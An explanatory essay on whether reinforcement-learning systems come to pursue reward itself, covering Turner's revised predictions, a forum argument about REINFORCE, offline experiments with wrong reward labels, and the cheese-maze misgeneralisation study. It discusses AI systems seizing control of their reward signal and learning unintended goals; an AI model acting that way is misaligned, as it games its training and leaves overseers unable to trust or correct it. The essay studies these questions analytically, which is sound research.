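Turner has withdrawn one of his original arguments, that an agent would develop other values before it learned about reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts that are already present. He now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. To count as a counterexample, a system would have to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, by influencing the reward signal itself.

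### The survival-instinct paper as evidence

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where much of this dispute takes place, introduced the wrong-reward results into it during a discussion of evolution. Many people argue that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness but humans mostly pursue other things, and that AI systems may likewise end up with goals unlike their training objective. The commenter replied that fitness and reward both measure how strongly a process changes something, and that neither is the thing selected for.

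The argument starts from the REINFORCE formula, in which the return multiplies the gradient and so works like a learning rate. Over many episodes, the total change to the network is a weighted sum of gradients from the actions the policy took. The rewards therefore determine only how far the weights move in each of the directions set by those actions. The commenter concludes that past action trajectories supply most of the information the network learns from, and quotes the abstract of the survival-instinct paper in support.

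Reward can still be important even if the claim about information is true. The earlier model answers a question correctly with probability 0.5. Making the right answer more likely and making the wrong answer more likely move the model's preference in opposite directions along the same line, whatever the reward is. The reward determines the direction, which may take only one bit of information to specify but decides whether the model learns to answer correctly or incorrectly.

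In online training, the trajectories also depend on the reward. A policy's actions in its thousandth episode reflect the rewards from the previous 999, so separating the effects of reward and trajectories is somewhat artificial. Offline experiments can separate them more cleanly, because the experimenter can change the reward labels without changing the trajectories.

But those experiments don't support the idea that reward is a multiplier. If it were, training with every reward set to zero would leave the system unchanged, as it does with REINFORCE. ATAC and PSPI, however, learned to keep a robot hopping or standing from such data. Their loss functions add the reward to the estimated value of the next state, so a zero reward removes only that one term.

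Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is closer to what the commenter describes, since its rewards set the weight of each update. But the policy still learns to copy the data when every reward is zero. The weights also can't be negative, so AWR slightly pushes up the probability of even a terrible recorded action, whereas REINFORCE with a negative return makes the policy less likely to repeat the actions it took.

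In the quoted abstract, Li and colleagues say that robustness to wrong rewards is uncharacteristic of online reinforcement learning, which is known to be sensitive to reward design. The passage is therefore evidence about offline algorithms that tend to stay close to their data. It counts against applying the same conclusion to REINFORCE, the online method whose formula the comment relies on.

The experiments support the weaker claim that the data can matter more than the reward labels. Deleting the recorded falls from walker2d-medium ruined conservative Q-learning's results even with the true rewards, whereas changing the labels hardly affected ATAC on hopper-medium. The labels can also matter more than the data, as on halfcheetah-medium-expert, where negating them moved implicit Q-learning to the slower of the two recorded gaits.

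Another LessWrong contributor, writing about language models trained on human ratings, used the paper to argue that offline training is surprisingly robust to badly specified rewards, and that alignment researchers should have paid more attention to the instability of online learning. A commenter interpreted the paper differently, replying that if the data contain no attempts at anything new, the algorithm has no information about what new actions would lead to. This interpretation is closer to the theory of pessimism, and it implies that the robustness depends on what the data contain. The robustness also depends on the algorithm, since the simplest method for training a language model on stored answers does not include pessimism.

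### The mouse and the cheese

The comment also describes an experiment by Langosco and co-authors, who trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers moved it, the mouse kept going to the upper right corner.

Many alignment researchers treat this as a warning, because the mouse learned something other than the intended goal. The commenter sees the mouse's behaviour as consistent, because training had reinforced trajectories that led to the upper right and the mouse kept following such trajectories. On this view, people can predict a trained system better by looking at the behaviour that training reinforced than by asking what its "true goal" is.

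But every successful trajectory in training ended both at the corner and at the cheese. If the mouse had followed the cheese to its new place, one could equally have said that it was still doing what training had reinforced. Another participant made a related objection, asking how this way of thinking could ever lead to a false prediction. It could do so only if its proponents specified in advance which feature of the past trajectories would carry over to a new situation.

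The mouse also cannot have memorised a route, because the mazes were randomly generated and the sequence of turns that reached the corner in one maze would usually hit a wall in another. Its network must have learned something that works across layouts, and "head for the upper right corner" describes that at least as well as "repeat past trajectories". Heading for the corner sounds like a goal, though not the one the researchers intended.

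In the maze experiment, Langosco and co-authors trained a policy and then changed its environment, which tests how that network behaves in a new situation. Li and colleagues kept the environment fixed in their wrong-reward experiments, but changed the reward labels and trained a new policy each time, which tests how the training process responds to its inputs.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

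Observing a policy is never enough to identify the reward it is optimal for. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that every policy is optimal if all rewards are zero, because all policies then get the same return. Any policy with one fixed action per state is also optimal for a less trivial reward, which is 1 for taking that action and 0 for anything else. An observer could therefore describe a broken robot that spins in circles as maximising a reward for spinning.

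The problem gets worse if the agent may be bad at pursuing its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that an observer cannot separate an agent's goal from its mistakes using behaviour alone, even by preferring the simplest explanation. The robot that steps in state B is an example.

| Supposed goal | Supposed way of choosing | Resulting action |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping is worth 1, stopping 0 | Takes the action with the highest value | Step |
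| Stepping is worth −1, stopping 0 | Takes the action with the lowest value | Step |
| Nothing has any value | Follows a fixed rule to step | Step |

The robot's behaviour is consistent with the second row, though nobody would seriously propose it for a robot. People exclude it based on assumptions about how agents choose.

Retraining experiments can replace some of those assumptions with evidence, because the experimenter sets the reward labels and knows the algorithm's code. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, if the algorithm ignored its labels, the trained policy should have run at about the same speed with true and negated labels. If it minimised labelled reward, the policy should have run faster with the negated ones. Implicit Q-learning switched to the slower gait when the labels were negated, which counts against both hypotheses. Of the three hypotheses compared earlier, only return maximisation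 within the data support fits the results on both halfcheetah-medium-expert and hopper.

The experiments also don't settle whether "stay inside the data" or "stay upright" better describes what the system pursues, because the two goals lead to nearly the same behaviour once the recorded falls are deleted from the hopper data. An experimenter could distinguish them by switching off the rule that ends an episode after a fall and adding long recordings of a robot lying on the floor. If a pessimistic algorithm with negated labels then learned to lie down, "stay inside the data" would be the better description, whereas a robot that stayed upright would suggest that something else was keeping it up.

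Retraining cannot show what a particular network pursues, because each run produces a different network. The hopper policies are also a poor test for reward-seeking as Turner defines it. They receive no information about reward and have no button to press, so they never face a choice between reward and the task. Their failure to seek reward is no evidence that a language model, which can read about its own training, would also fail to seek it.

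The name "survival instinct" can mislead for a similar reason. When ATAC's finished policy controls the robot, it does not use the pessimistic value estimates or measure its distance from the data. The network might still encode something like a preferred posture, and researchers could test for this by pushing the robot into positions missing from the data and seeing whether it recovers. Recovery would not prove that the robot had a goal, since reflexes that worked well in unfamiliar positions would produce the same movements. To distinguish a goal from reflexes, researchers would have to examine the network itself, for example by finding an internal signal that seems to represent the posture, changing it, and checking whether the robot then moves towards a different posture.
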